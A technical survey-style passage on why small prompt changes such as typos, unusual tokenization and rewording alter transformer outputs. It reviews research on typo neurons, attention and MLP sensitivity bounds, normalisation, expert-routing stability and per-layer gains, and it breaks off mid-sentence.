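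A typo changes a word's spelling and usually adds a token. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave each model definitions such as "a young swan", asked for the word ("cygnet"), and kept only the items it answered correctly. They then ran these definitions with a typo ("you/neg") and with the correct spelling forced into the same number of tokens ("y/oung").

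One typo in an important word lowered accuracy from 100% to 69% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to between 94% and 96% in the largest models of each family. To find neurons that respond to the typo itself, Tsuji and colleagues scored each one by

Δ = activation with typo − max(activation when clean, activation when split)

averaged over many definitions. They called the top 0.5% typo neurons. All the models had many of these in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in the last fifth. The proposed division of labour is that early and late layers repair a word from its neighbouring fragments, while middle layers use the wider context. In Gemma 2, more typo neurons were active between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the model answered correctly despite the typo.

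Setting the typo neurons to zero lowered accuracy, but not only on misspelled prompts:

| Model | Typo prompts, intact model | Typo prompts, random neurons off | Typo prompts, typo neurons off | Clean prompts, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 96% | 85% | 93% |

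Every intact model scored 100% on clean prompts. Without these neurons, Gemma 2 2B lost 16 points on clean prompts and 13 on misspelled ones. Only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, clearly lost more on misspelled prompts than on clean ones. Most of these neurons therefore seem to process words and grammar in general, which also helps with typos.

The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker. When the prompt contained a typo, the heads that changed most tended to spread their attention more evenly over the text. Removing 1.5% of the heads, chosen by how much they changed, cut Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on misspelled prompts to 67%, but removing the same number at random cut it to 33%. In some smaller models, the chosen heads mattered more than random ones. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell to 41% without the chosen heads, compared with 88% without random ones. The method also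 can't distinguish a component that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts. One of the heads it picked out in Gemma 2 9B normally tracks sentence boundaries.

A more extreme test shows more clearly when repair happens. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models correctly spelled questions one character at a time. At each layer, they checked whether the usual word tokens were among the five entries in the embedding table closest to the vectors in the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, about 96% of the tokens reappeared at the best layer, most of them early in the network.

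They then removed the direction for each recovered word from the vectors at its characters, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy fell sharply if they started in the early layers but barely changed if they started in the late ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the words had reappeared in the early layers, yet removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word in early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy.

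This suggests that the network must reassemble a broken word early for the result to be useful. The many late typo neurons in Llama 3 may therefore be reacting to typos more than repairing them, though a misspelled word may need a different repair from a correctly spelled word split into pieces. Recovery also doesn't predict performance well across model families. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 51% to 55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered more, 56% to 71%, but lost 31 to 36 points.

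### The same text in different tokens

Splitting a correctly spelled text in an unusual way changes the tokens but not the text. "Revolution", normally one token, might become "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. Zheng and colleagues tried this on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When each character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% respectively.

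An unusual split sometimes improves accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models that had only been pre-trained did far worse. Given a request tokenized into single characters, one began its reply "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues argue that such a model interprets the request correctly but treats the odd tokens as misspellings, and predicts that more will follow. The shift in its probabilities would then be a reasonable forecast of how such a text continues. Fine-tuning on example conversations removes most of the problem, apparently because the reply is a separate turn that need not match the style of the request.

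Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo 2 7B a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in the normal ones. The average loss on the second copy was about 0.06 per token, compared with 2.5 without the first copy. This corresponds to a typical probability of 94% instead of 8% for each correct token, so the model was clearly using the unusual copy to predict the normal one. This ability developed gradually during pre-training.

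Over the same period, the distance between the final token's vectors for the two versions of a prompt shrank at every plotted layer except the last, where it grew. That last vector differs from the one before it only by a normalisation, so the growth comes from rescaling.

The remaining difference can still change the answer. For one programming problem, only 13 of 256 alternative splits of the prompt led to a program that passed its tests. Across a set of 164 such problems, re-splitting the prompt did more harm than keyboard typos, perhaps because it usually added more tokens. Jain and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less performance, but the loss varied by family. It was very small for Qwen3-8B and much larger for the Gemma and Pythia models.

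When writing, models can also treat two encodings of the same word as different words. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes the model wrote the same word in different tokens. In 72% of these cases with Gemma 3 4B, the model replaced one single token with another, typically switching between the versions with and without a leading space. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the model treats the new token as a new word. The brackets used to mark the words may be a simpler cause in some cases, because brackets can change whether a word's token includes a space.

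### Do tokenizer choice and varied training help?

To isolate the tokenizer's role, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. They tested the models on simple questions in five languages, with realistic changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual characters. Depending on the tokenizer, the models lost an average of 17% to 27% of their accuracy. The model using TokenMonster, a tokenizer that limits the number of ways it can encode the same word, lost the least. Avoiding multi-letter tokens doesn't make a model insensitive to small changes. The model whose tokenizer splits text into single bytes lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11%, but it lost 22% overall, about the same as several models with ordinary tokenizers.

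Model size made little difference in this test. Models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively. Size mattered more for noise such as typos, which fits the finding by Tsuji and colleagues that larger models handle typos better.

Training on varied splits can greatly reduce the accuracy a model loses when text is split into unusual tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on normal tokens only, the model scored 94.0% on normally tokenised puzzles and 29.8 points less on random splits. When they randomly split tokens during fine-tuning, adding as many splits as there were tokens, it scored 95.0% on normally tokenised puzzles and 0.3 points less on random splits.

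A search for harmful splits reduced the normally trained model's score to 6.1%, but a model trained on evenly sampled splits still scored 69.6%. Protection was only mild when a much smaller model saw varied splits in pre-training alone, or when a larger model was given ten re-split examples in its prompt with no extra training.

These experiments left the spelling intact. To handle misspelled text, Tao and colleagues continued training several models on noisy text. This lowered the average divergence at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, but the spread between models rose from 4.9% to about 12%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned two Qwen models to classify news and sentiment. Noisy training raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points when 30% of characters were wrong, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases.

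## Which operations in the network can magnify a small change?

After tokenization, the difference between the model's activations on two prompts passes through the same few operations in every layer: multiplication by fixed matrices, attention, the MLP, normalisation and, in many models, the choice of experts. An operation's gain is the size of the difference after it divided by the size before it. The operation magnifies the difference if its gain is above 1 and shrinks it if the gain is below 1.

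For very small changes, an operation's derivatives determine its gain. An operation with many inputs and outputs has one derivative for each input-output pair, and the table of these derivatives is the Jacobian matrix.

Multiplication by a fixed matrix is the simplest case, because its Jacobian is the matrix itself. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.1. A difference in the first entry triples, while a difference in the second shrinks to a tenth of its size. The largest gain in any direction is the matrix's norm, written ‖W‖, which is 3 here. A matrix's gain depends only on the direction of the difference, but the gains of the other operations also depend on the vectors they receive, so the same edit can have a large effect in one prompt and almost none in another.

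### Attention

Suppose an attention head at the final "the" of "She put the milk in the" divides its attention between two earlier positions, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. If v1 and v2 are the same entry of the two value vectors, and s1 and s2 are the scores, the head's output for that entry is

o = w·v1 + (1 − w)·v2, with w = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1))

Its derivative with respect to the first score is

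do/ds1 = w(1 − w)(v1 − v2)

The factor w(1 − w) is the slope of the two-token softmax again. The output responds most when the head is undecided and the two values differ:

| Weight on first position | v1 | v2 | Change in output per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 3 | −1 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.9 | 0.025 |

In the last row, the head splits its attention as evenly as in the first, but shifting attention from one position to the other would hardly change its output because both positions hold nearly the same value.

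A large change can have a large effect even where the derivative is small. If the score difference s1 − s2 goes from 5 to −5, the output with values of 3 and −1 goes from 2.97 to −0.97. The slope is below 0.03 at both ends but much steeper in between.

With more than two positions, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the score for position j becomes w(j)(v(j) − o), where w(j) is the attention weight on that position, v(j) is its value vector, and o is the current output. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions gives each a weight of 0.01, so a small change in one score has little effect on the output. The effect is largest when the head splits its attention about equally between two positions.

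The attention scores themselves can change a lot. Changing a key by Δk changes its score with a query q by q·Δk divided by the square root of the head's dimension. If the query has length 20 and the dimension is 64, moving the key by 2 raises the score by 5 when the move is in the query's direction and leaves it unchanged when the move is at right angles to the query.

When one word changes, its key and its value both change. For small changes the output moves by roughly

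Δo ≈ w·Δv1 + w(1 − w)(v1 − v2)·Δs1

The first term cannot exceed the change in the value, because w is at most 1, but the second can, because it depends on how far apart the existing values are. So a change that barely alters the content at a position can still have a large effect by redirecting attention to different content.

### Is there a limit to how steep attention can be?

Mathematicians describe such a limit with a Lipschitz constant. A function f has the Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

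‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. For a smooth function, K is the largest gain of the Jacobian at any input. The function tanh has K = 1, since its slope never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes the constant as a measure of worst-case sensitivity.

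Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be of any size. The core of the proof works even when each position holds a single number x(i) instead of a vector. The output at position i is then a weighted average of all the numbers, with weights proportional to exp(a·x(i)·x(j)) for some constant a. If x(i) is zero, every score is zero, all N weights are equal, and the output is the plain average. At that point, its derivative with respect to x(i) is

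a · (variance of the numbers) + 1/N

The variance can be as large as one likes, so the derivative can be too.

For example, when a = 1 and the numbers are 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7 and the derivative is 67. Moving the first number from 0 to 0.1 changes the scores of the other two to 1 and −1, which moves the output at the first position from 0 to 5.8. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, a move of 0.01 takes the output from 0 to 57.5. The head's attention is evenly spread at first, but this change in the query shifts all the scores at once, raising those of the large positive numbers and lowering those of the large negative ones.

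A language model's attention blocks never receive inputs of unlimited size, because normalisation comes first. Kim and colleagues point out that attention does have a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, though its value depends on the bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. For a single head of the masked kind that language models use, with n positions and input vectors no longer than R,

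K ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the prompt's length. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, it is 24.6 for 100 positions and 49.0 for 400.

The formula combines the changes at all n positions, so its result can grow with prompt length even if no single position becomes more sensitive. Suppose 100 positions all attend to the same vector and copy it. If that vector moves by 1, each output moves by 1, and the combined change has length √100 = 10. The next-token prediction directly uses only the last of these outputs, which has moved by 1.

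Castin and colleagues also measured the largest gain at particular inputs, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In two versions of BERT, an older language model, and in an untrained GPT-2, the gain grew roughly as the fourth root of the passage's length, so a passage had to be 16 times as long for the gain to double. They got square-root growth with inputs they constructed, such as one vector of length R with all the others pointing the same way at half that length. They fed these vectors directly into the attention layer, and there may be no prompt that produces them. If all the vectors are identical and the value matrix leaves them unchanged, the gain is exactly 1 however many there are.

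In the trained GPT-2, the gain sometimes grew faster than the square root of passage length, likely because longer passages in this model also had input vectors of a different size. The bound assumes a fixed R, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Bounds like these assume the worst input and the worst direction of change, so they reveal little about the effect of an ordinary edit to a prompt. Even the gains measured on real text are the largest over all directions at that input. Replacing "milk" with "cake" moves the vectors in one particular direction, which may have a much smaller gain. A low bound would guarantee stability, but we can't tell from a high one whether an ordinary edit would be magnified.

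One way to get a tighter bound is to take the attention weights into account. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived

gain ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · m)

where P is the table of attention weights, X is the matrix of input vectors, and m is the largest gain of the softmax at any position. For a head that divides its attention between two positions, m is 2w(1 − w). This is twice the earlier factor because it allows both scores to move and counts the change in both weights. It is 0.5 for an even split and 0.02 for a split of 99% to 1%. For attention spread evenly over 100 positions it is 0.01. The softmax gain never exceeds 0.5, so any strong magnification in attention has to come from the vectors and matrices around the softmax.

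The term ‖P‖ is close to 1 when every position spreads its attention evenly, but it reaches √n when all n positions attend only to the same position, as in the copying example. In tests on 5,000 images, Yudin and colleagues found their bound closer to the true gain than earlier bounds in every layer of a large image model, but they didn't test language models.

### Gated MLPs

Where the basic MLP computes one list of numbers, the gated version in most current language models computes two from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry. In Li (2025), *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, the formula is

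MLP(u) = (σ(uW1) ⊙ uW2) · W3

where ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product and σ for a non-linear function. The first list acts as a gate on the second. For one entry, call the number that goes into the gate a and the number it multiplies b. In the common variant SwiGLU, the product is

h = g(a) · b, with g(a) = a / (1 + exp(−a))

The function g is close to zero when a is well below zero and close to a when a is well above it. A small change in the inputs changes the product by

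Δh ≈ g′(a)·b·Δa + g(a)·Δb

so each factor sets the gain for changes in the other. With a = −4 the gate is nearly closed, and doubling b from 10 to 20 moves h only from −0.7 to −1.4. With a = 4 the gate is open, and the same doubling moves h from 39 to 79.

A change can also open the gate. If b is 10 and a goes from −2 to 2, h goes from −2.4 to 17.6. If b is 0.1, the same change in a moves h by only 0.2. A word that doesn't change b can therefore change how much b affects the rest of the network.

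A gated MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so it also has no finite Lipschitz constant. When a and b are both 4, the gated output h is 15.7, and when both are 8, it is 64. For large positive inputs, h grows like x², so its slope keeps increasing. A basic MLP has a finite Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its matrices' norms, provided the slope of its non-linear function never exceeds 1. As with attention, normalising the input limits the slope of the gated version.

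The last matrix, W3, sums the contributions of thousands of such entries. If several gates open together, their contributions may reinforce or cancel one another, so the change in a single entry doesn't determine the change in the MLP's output.

### Normalisation

Normalisation keeps the inputs to attention and the MLP within bounds, but it has a gain of its own. RMSNorm rescales a vector h to the length √d, and its Jacobian is

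(√d / ‖h‖) · (I − uuᵀ)

where u is the direction of h and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The second factor removes the part of a small change that lies along h, since making a vector slightly longer doesn't alter its direction. The first factor multiplies whatever is left by √d/‖h‖, which is large for short vectors and small for long ones.

With the 2,880 entries of gpt-oss-120b's vectors, √d is about 54. A change of length 1 at right angles to h then has these effects:

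| Length of h | Gain | Change after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | about 11 |
| 50 | 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.11 | about 0.11 |

The effect of a change depends on its size relative to the vector. A change of 1 turns a vector of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but a vector of length 500 by only about a tenth of a degree. The same is true in the final normalisation before the logits, so a late change in a long vector must be correspondingly large to alter the prediction.

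The gain of the plain normalisation formula is unbounded as the input vector approaches zero, because a tiny change can point a very short vector in any direction. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the gain finite. The formula from Castin and colleagues bounds only the gain of attention itself, so the gain of a whole attention block also includes the factor √d/‖h‖ from the normalisation before it.

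LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. It can therefore magnify a difference even in a long vector, if the entries are nearly equal. For example, it turns (100, 100.1) into (−1, 1) and (100.1, 100) into (1, −1), so two inputs that differ by about a thousandth of their length become exact opposites. RMSNorm would keep the difference at about a thousandth of the vectors' length.

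### Choosing experts

Mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss-120b, use a router to choose experts for each token. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that every openly available model in the top fifty of the LMArena leaderboard used this design when they wrote the paper.

The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one logit per expert and keeps the k experts with the highest logits. Typically, a softmax over those k logits gives each of these experts a weight, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs.

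Suppose k is 2 and the three highest logits are 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. The first expert gets 73% of the weight and the second gets 27%. If a small change in the prompt raises the third logit to 2.02, the third expert replaces the second and takes over its 27%. If the second expert's output in some direction is 5 and the third's is −5, the layer's output in that direction falls by 2.7. If the second and third logits were a millionth apart, a change of two millionths would cause almost the same jump.

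This is a true discontinuity because, at the boundary, the output jumps by a fixed amount however small the change in the input. No Lipschitz constant can bound that change, even for bounded inputs. A dense network, which has no router, is continuous, assuming exact arithmetic and the small constant in the normalisation. It may be very steep, as in the example with 100 and −100, but a small enough change in the vectors will keep the change in its output as small as one likes.

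The distinction between a steep change and a jump matters less for prompt edits than for arbitrarily small changes to the input, because every edit replaces at least one whole token vector. Over a step of that size, the output of a steep dense network can change as much as that of a network that jumps. A jump can also be small, either because the two experts give similar outputs or because the borderline expert has little weight, as it often does in a model that uses eight experts at once.

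Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give a condition under which the same experts stay selected. The routing margin γ is the k-th highest logit minus the next one. The selection can't change if

every logit changes by less than γ/2

The logits of the lowest chosen expert and the highest rejected one differ by γ, so the two can't swap places if each logit changes by less than γ/2. For example, if the router chooses eight experts, and the eighth-highest logit is 1.30 and the ninth is 1.10, the selection stays the same as long as every logit changes by less than 0.10. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since raising every logit by 5 would violate it without changing the selection.

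Most directions of change in a token's vector also have no effect on the router. Only differences between logits matter, so a router with 64 experts responds to at most 63 directions, even if the token vectors have 2,048 entries. On average, random noise in such a vector has only about 3% of its squared length in those 63 directions. The change caused by a real edit might have much more or much less.

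### How often does noise change the experts?

Two studies measured the overlap between the experts chosen with and without noise in the router's input, and their results seem to disagree. Li reports an overlap of 0.650 for a version of IBM's Granite model with 3 billion parameters and 40 experts. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, report 0.97 for a model of the OLMoE design, which picks 8 of 64 experts with an ordinary router.

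Both use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. It falls quickly, since replacing one expert out of eight leaves seven in both sets and nine in at least one, which gives 0.78. Replacing two gives 0.60. An average of 0.97 would result if a single expert were replaced for about one token in seven and none were replaced for the rest.

The noise levels are probably much further apart than they look. Li adds random noise to each entry of the vector, with a standard deviation set as a fraction of the average length of the whole vector. At a fraction of 0.01, which Li chose for a comparison between layers, the noise across all 1,536 entries is about 39% as long as the average vector. Yang and colleagues use a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 per entry. If the entries have a typical size of 1, as they do after plain RMSNorm, that noise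 is only 2% as long as the vector. So if the 0.650 comes from the 0.01 level, Li's noise was about twenty times as strong as Yang and colleagues' noise, relative to the vectors.

Results from a single model show that a difference in noise could account for the whole gap. Li and Wicker measured the overlap for the ordinary router of a Qwen model at four noise settings:

| Noise setting | Overlap |
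|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.938 |
| 0.002 | 0.924 |
| 0.005 | 0.614 |
| 0.010 | 0.532 |

The choice of layers also makes the Granite figure of 0.650 understate the stability of the model as a whole. Li first tested every layer and found the selection least stable in the first two, the last four and a few in between. The figure is an average over layers picked for this instability.

The models also differ, since Li fine-tuned an existing model on science questions and Yang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 10 billion tokens, which is little by current standards. The design of the router matters too. Under the same noise, Yang and colleagues got an overlap of 0.83 from a router that reduced each vector to two dimensions before taking dot products. The overlap rose to 0.99 when they also limited how much the vector's length could affect the score.

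Comparing routers by the raw gap between their two highest logits can be misleading. One router that Yang and colleagues tested scores experts by the angle between vectors. Its two highest logits were less than 0.2 apart for 94% of tokens, yet noise left the top expert unchanged for 96% of tokens, apparently because the logits moved very little.

Selecting different experts doesn't necessarily change the answer. In another experiment, Li replaced the fixed selection in one layer at a time with a random draw that favoured experts with higher logits. This clearly lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions when done in either of the first two layers, but accuracy stayed about the same for most of the later layers.

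Labzin and colleagues replaced the routing information in some layers of OLMoE with predictions from earlier layers. The predictions recovered about 70% of the experts that the model would have chosen, and the average loss rose by 0.118. This means the probability of the correct token was typically about 11% lower, for instance 44% instead of 50%. A drop of that size is enough to flip a near tie, and a few tokens may have shifted much more than the average.

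## Does a change grow or shrink as it passes through the layers?

The difference caused by an edit to a prompt passes through dozens of layers, and each layer acts on the previous one's output. Because the gains multiply, the difference can end up much larger or much smaller than it began, even if every layer has a gain close to 1.

### How the gains combine

Let h(l) stand for the vectors at all token positions as they enter layer l, and f for everything that the layer adds to them:

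h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

The layer's Jacobian is then

J(l) = I + D(l)

where D(l) is the derivative of f, which combines the derivatives of attention, the MLP and normalisation. The I is there because the layer also passes on h(l) itself. By the chain rule, a very small difference Δh(0) in the embeddings becomes, after L layers,

Δh(L) ≈ J(L−1) · … · J(1) · J(0) · Δh(0)

With two layers, the product is

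(I + D(1))(I + D(0)) = I + D(0) + D(1) + D(1)D(0)

With two layers, the output difference is therefore the sum of the original difference, each layer's response to it, and the second layer's response to the first layer's response. With 32 layers, the sum has more than four billion terms. Because the identity term I carries a difference forward unchanged, the difference persists unless the layers' responses cancel it.

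If every layer multiplied the length of the difference by the same gain, the total gain would be that number raised to the power of L:

| Gain per layer | 12 layers | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| 1.05 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 21 | 2,048 |

Researchers often report the average logarithm of the gain per layer, log(total gain) / L, called a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. It is 0.095 for a gain of 1.1 per layer and −0.051 for a gain of 0.95. The term comes from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences keep growing exponentially. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a network has too few layers for the usual definition, which assumes infinitely many steps. A positive exponent over 32 layers shows that a difference grew, but it doesn't establish that the network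 is chaotic in the strict sense.

### Directions that grow and directions that shrink

A layer's gain, like that of a single matrix, depends on the direction of the difference. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, that it maps to perpendicular output directions. The matrix multiplies the length along each input direction by a number called a singular value.

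Suppose every layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second. After ten layers, a difference in the first entry has grown by a factor of 1,024, and a difference in the second has shrunk by the same factor. The average logarithm of the two gains is zero, so some differences can grow even when this average is zero.

Now suppose every other layer does the opposite, halving the first entry and doubling the second. Each layer's largest gain is still 2, but every second layer returns all differences to their original size. The layers' largest gains multiply only if consecutive layers stretch the same direction most.

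In real networks these directions line up poorly. Farid measured the largest gains in two small open models, using eight prompts of 16 tokens each. In the trained Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the most stretched direction had an exponent of 0.58 per layer, or a total gain of roughly 1,000, compared with about 220 before training. If the most stretched directions of all the layers had lined up perfectly, the trained model's total gain would have been in the tens of trillions. Training made the individual layers stretch changes much more, but it also made their directions line up less well, so the total gain grew much less than the increases in the individual layers would suggest.

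A gain of 1,000 applies only to the worst direction, and part of it comes from a general growth in the length of the vectors. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), residual-stream vectors often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this happens when the outputs that layers add point partly in the same direction as the stream. Normalisation removes any growth that the vectors and their difference share, so dividing the growth of the difference by the growth of the vectors gives a more informative measure.

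In many later layers, the difference between the two runs probably can't grow much relative to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and stays small until the last few layers. If a layer adds at most 5% of the stream's length in both runs, it can change the difference between them by at most 10% of that length.

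*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) analysed exact Jacobians and found that attention and the MLP expand perturbations, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied three larger models. They summarised how unevenly each Jacobian stretches different directions with its effective rank:

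effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i))

Here p(i) is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. If seven directions had equal gains and all others had zero gain, the effective rank would be 7. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer but only 6.7 for all 32 layers combined. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. As in Farid's models, the leading directions of neighbouring layers were barely more aligned than chance would produce.

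A low effective rank means only that a few gains are much larger than the rest. Two directions with gains of 1,000 and 100 have an effective rank of 1.06, even though differences along both grow at least a hundredfold. A low effective rank therefore doesn't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from one end of the network to the other.

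They also computed each Jacobian with only one token in the context. An attention head must then put all its weight on that token, whatever its score. Their figures therefore leave out the effect of shifting attention from one token to another, which can be one of the steepest parts of the network.

Averaging over prompts can hide growth too. If one prompt's Jacobian multiplies a direction by 3 and another's multiplies it by −3, their average is zero, although both triple the size of the difference. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that their singular values could differ greatly. An average mainly preserves directions that have a similar effect in many contexts.

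### Do prompts with the same meaning drift apart?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain the effects of wording by the distance between two prompts' vectors. They treat the log-probability of a token y as a function of the vector h at some layer. If g is the gradient, the list of derivatives of log p(y) with respect to the entries of h, then for nearby vectors

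log p(y | h1) − log p(y | h0) ≈ g · (h1 − h0)

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h1 − h0‖

as long as the linear approximation holds.

Liu and Chu took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put them into 12 templates with the same meaning. They ran these on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, the distance in Llama-3.2-3B rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of distance and gradient tended to rise in every model.

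They contrast this with an image classifier they trained, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They argue that language models instead push prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes it hard to keep the outputs the same.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They report a distance of 70 for the language models, which means they can't have scaled those vectors the same way. Because residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, the distance between the two prompts' vectors could have grown even if the angle between them had shrunk.

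Longer vectors alone wouldn't explain why the upper bound rises. If every vector at a layer were ten times as long and the output stayed the same, the distance would be ten times as large but the gradient would be a tenth as large, so the bound wouldn't change. A rising bound also doesn't mean that the effect grows. The effect is the difference between the log-probabilities of the token y under the two prompts, which is the same whichever layer one uses to bound it.

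The low values in early layers may also be misleading. Liu and Chu's formula uses one vector per prompt, apparently the one at the last position. Early in the network, most of the difference between two templates is at other positions. As attention heads copy information to the last position, the distance there grows, even if the total difference between the prompts doesn't grow.

A large upper bound is also compatible with a tiny change in the output. Suppose the gradient has length 0.5 and the distance is 70. The bound is then 35, which would allow almost any change in probability. But if the difference is at right angles to the gradient, the linear estimate of the change is zero. If the difference pointed in a random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the estimate would typically be about 0.6, because two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. The difference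 between two real prompts isn't random, but the bound ignores its direction.

The real change can also exceed the bound, because the slope at one point may not hold farther away. In the earlier example of an attention head switching between two positions, extrapolating from the starting slope gives a fall of about 0.27, but the output fell by almost 4. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors.

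The reported evidence for the bound is its correlation with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model answers correctly with one template in a pair but not the other. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound had higher scores. But each family had only two or three models, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

They also found that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models. Some of that variation may not affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

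Their steering test, a form of activation patching, is more direct. They replaced a prompt's vector at a chosen layer with the vector from another version of the prompt, then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer still was from its value in the other version. For Qwen1.5-4B on the science questions, the results were:

| Where they replaced the vector | Average difference in log-probability | As a ratio of probabilities |
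|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| After a quarter of the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| After half of the layers | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| After three quarters of the layers | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference also shrank in all the other models and datasets tested. This is good evidence that the replaced vector carries much of the template's effect, but it doesn't show that the length of the difference matters, because replacing the vector removes the parts of the difference that affect the output along with any that don't. The larger effect in later layers is unsurprising. Replacing the last position's vector after the final layer would make the two outputs match, because the logits depend only on that vector.

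### What predicts a broken answer?

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues tested whether a linear estimate can predict which rewordings make a model's answer wrong. They took 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six published rewordings. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 (8%) of the 2,394 rewordings of those questions wrong.

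For each wrong option j, they estimated the new margin of the correct answer from its original margin m(j), the gradient g(j) of that margin, and the difference Δh at the last position:

new margin ≈ m(j) + g(j) · Δh

An answer should break when the estimated margin of at least one option falls below zero. Halfway through the network, these estimated margins almost never fell below zero, even though there were 193 failures.

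The linear estimate also ranked the rewordings poorly. Hu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear estimate scored 0.683, while the original margin alone scored 0.869. They conclude only that the approximation failed at one position and one layer, since a gradient might work better elsewhere.

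They then measured how the difference actually changed between two layers. Their score combines the original margin, the distance between the two vectors at the earlier layer, and the gain from there to the later one:

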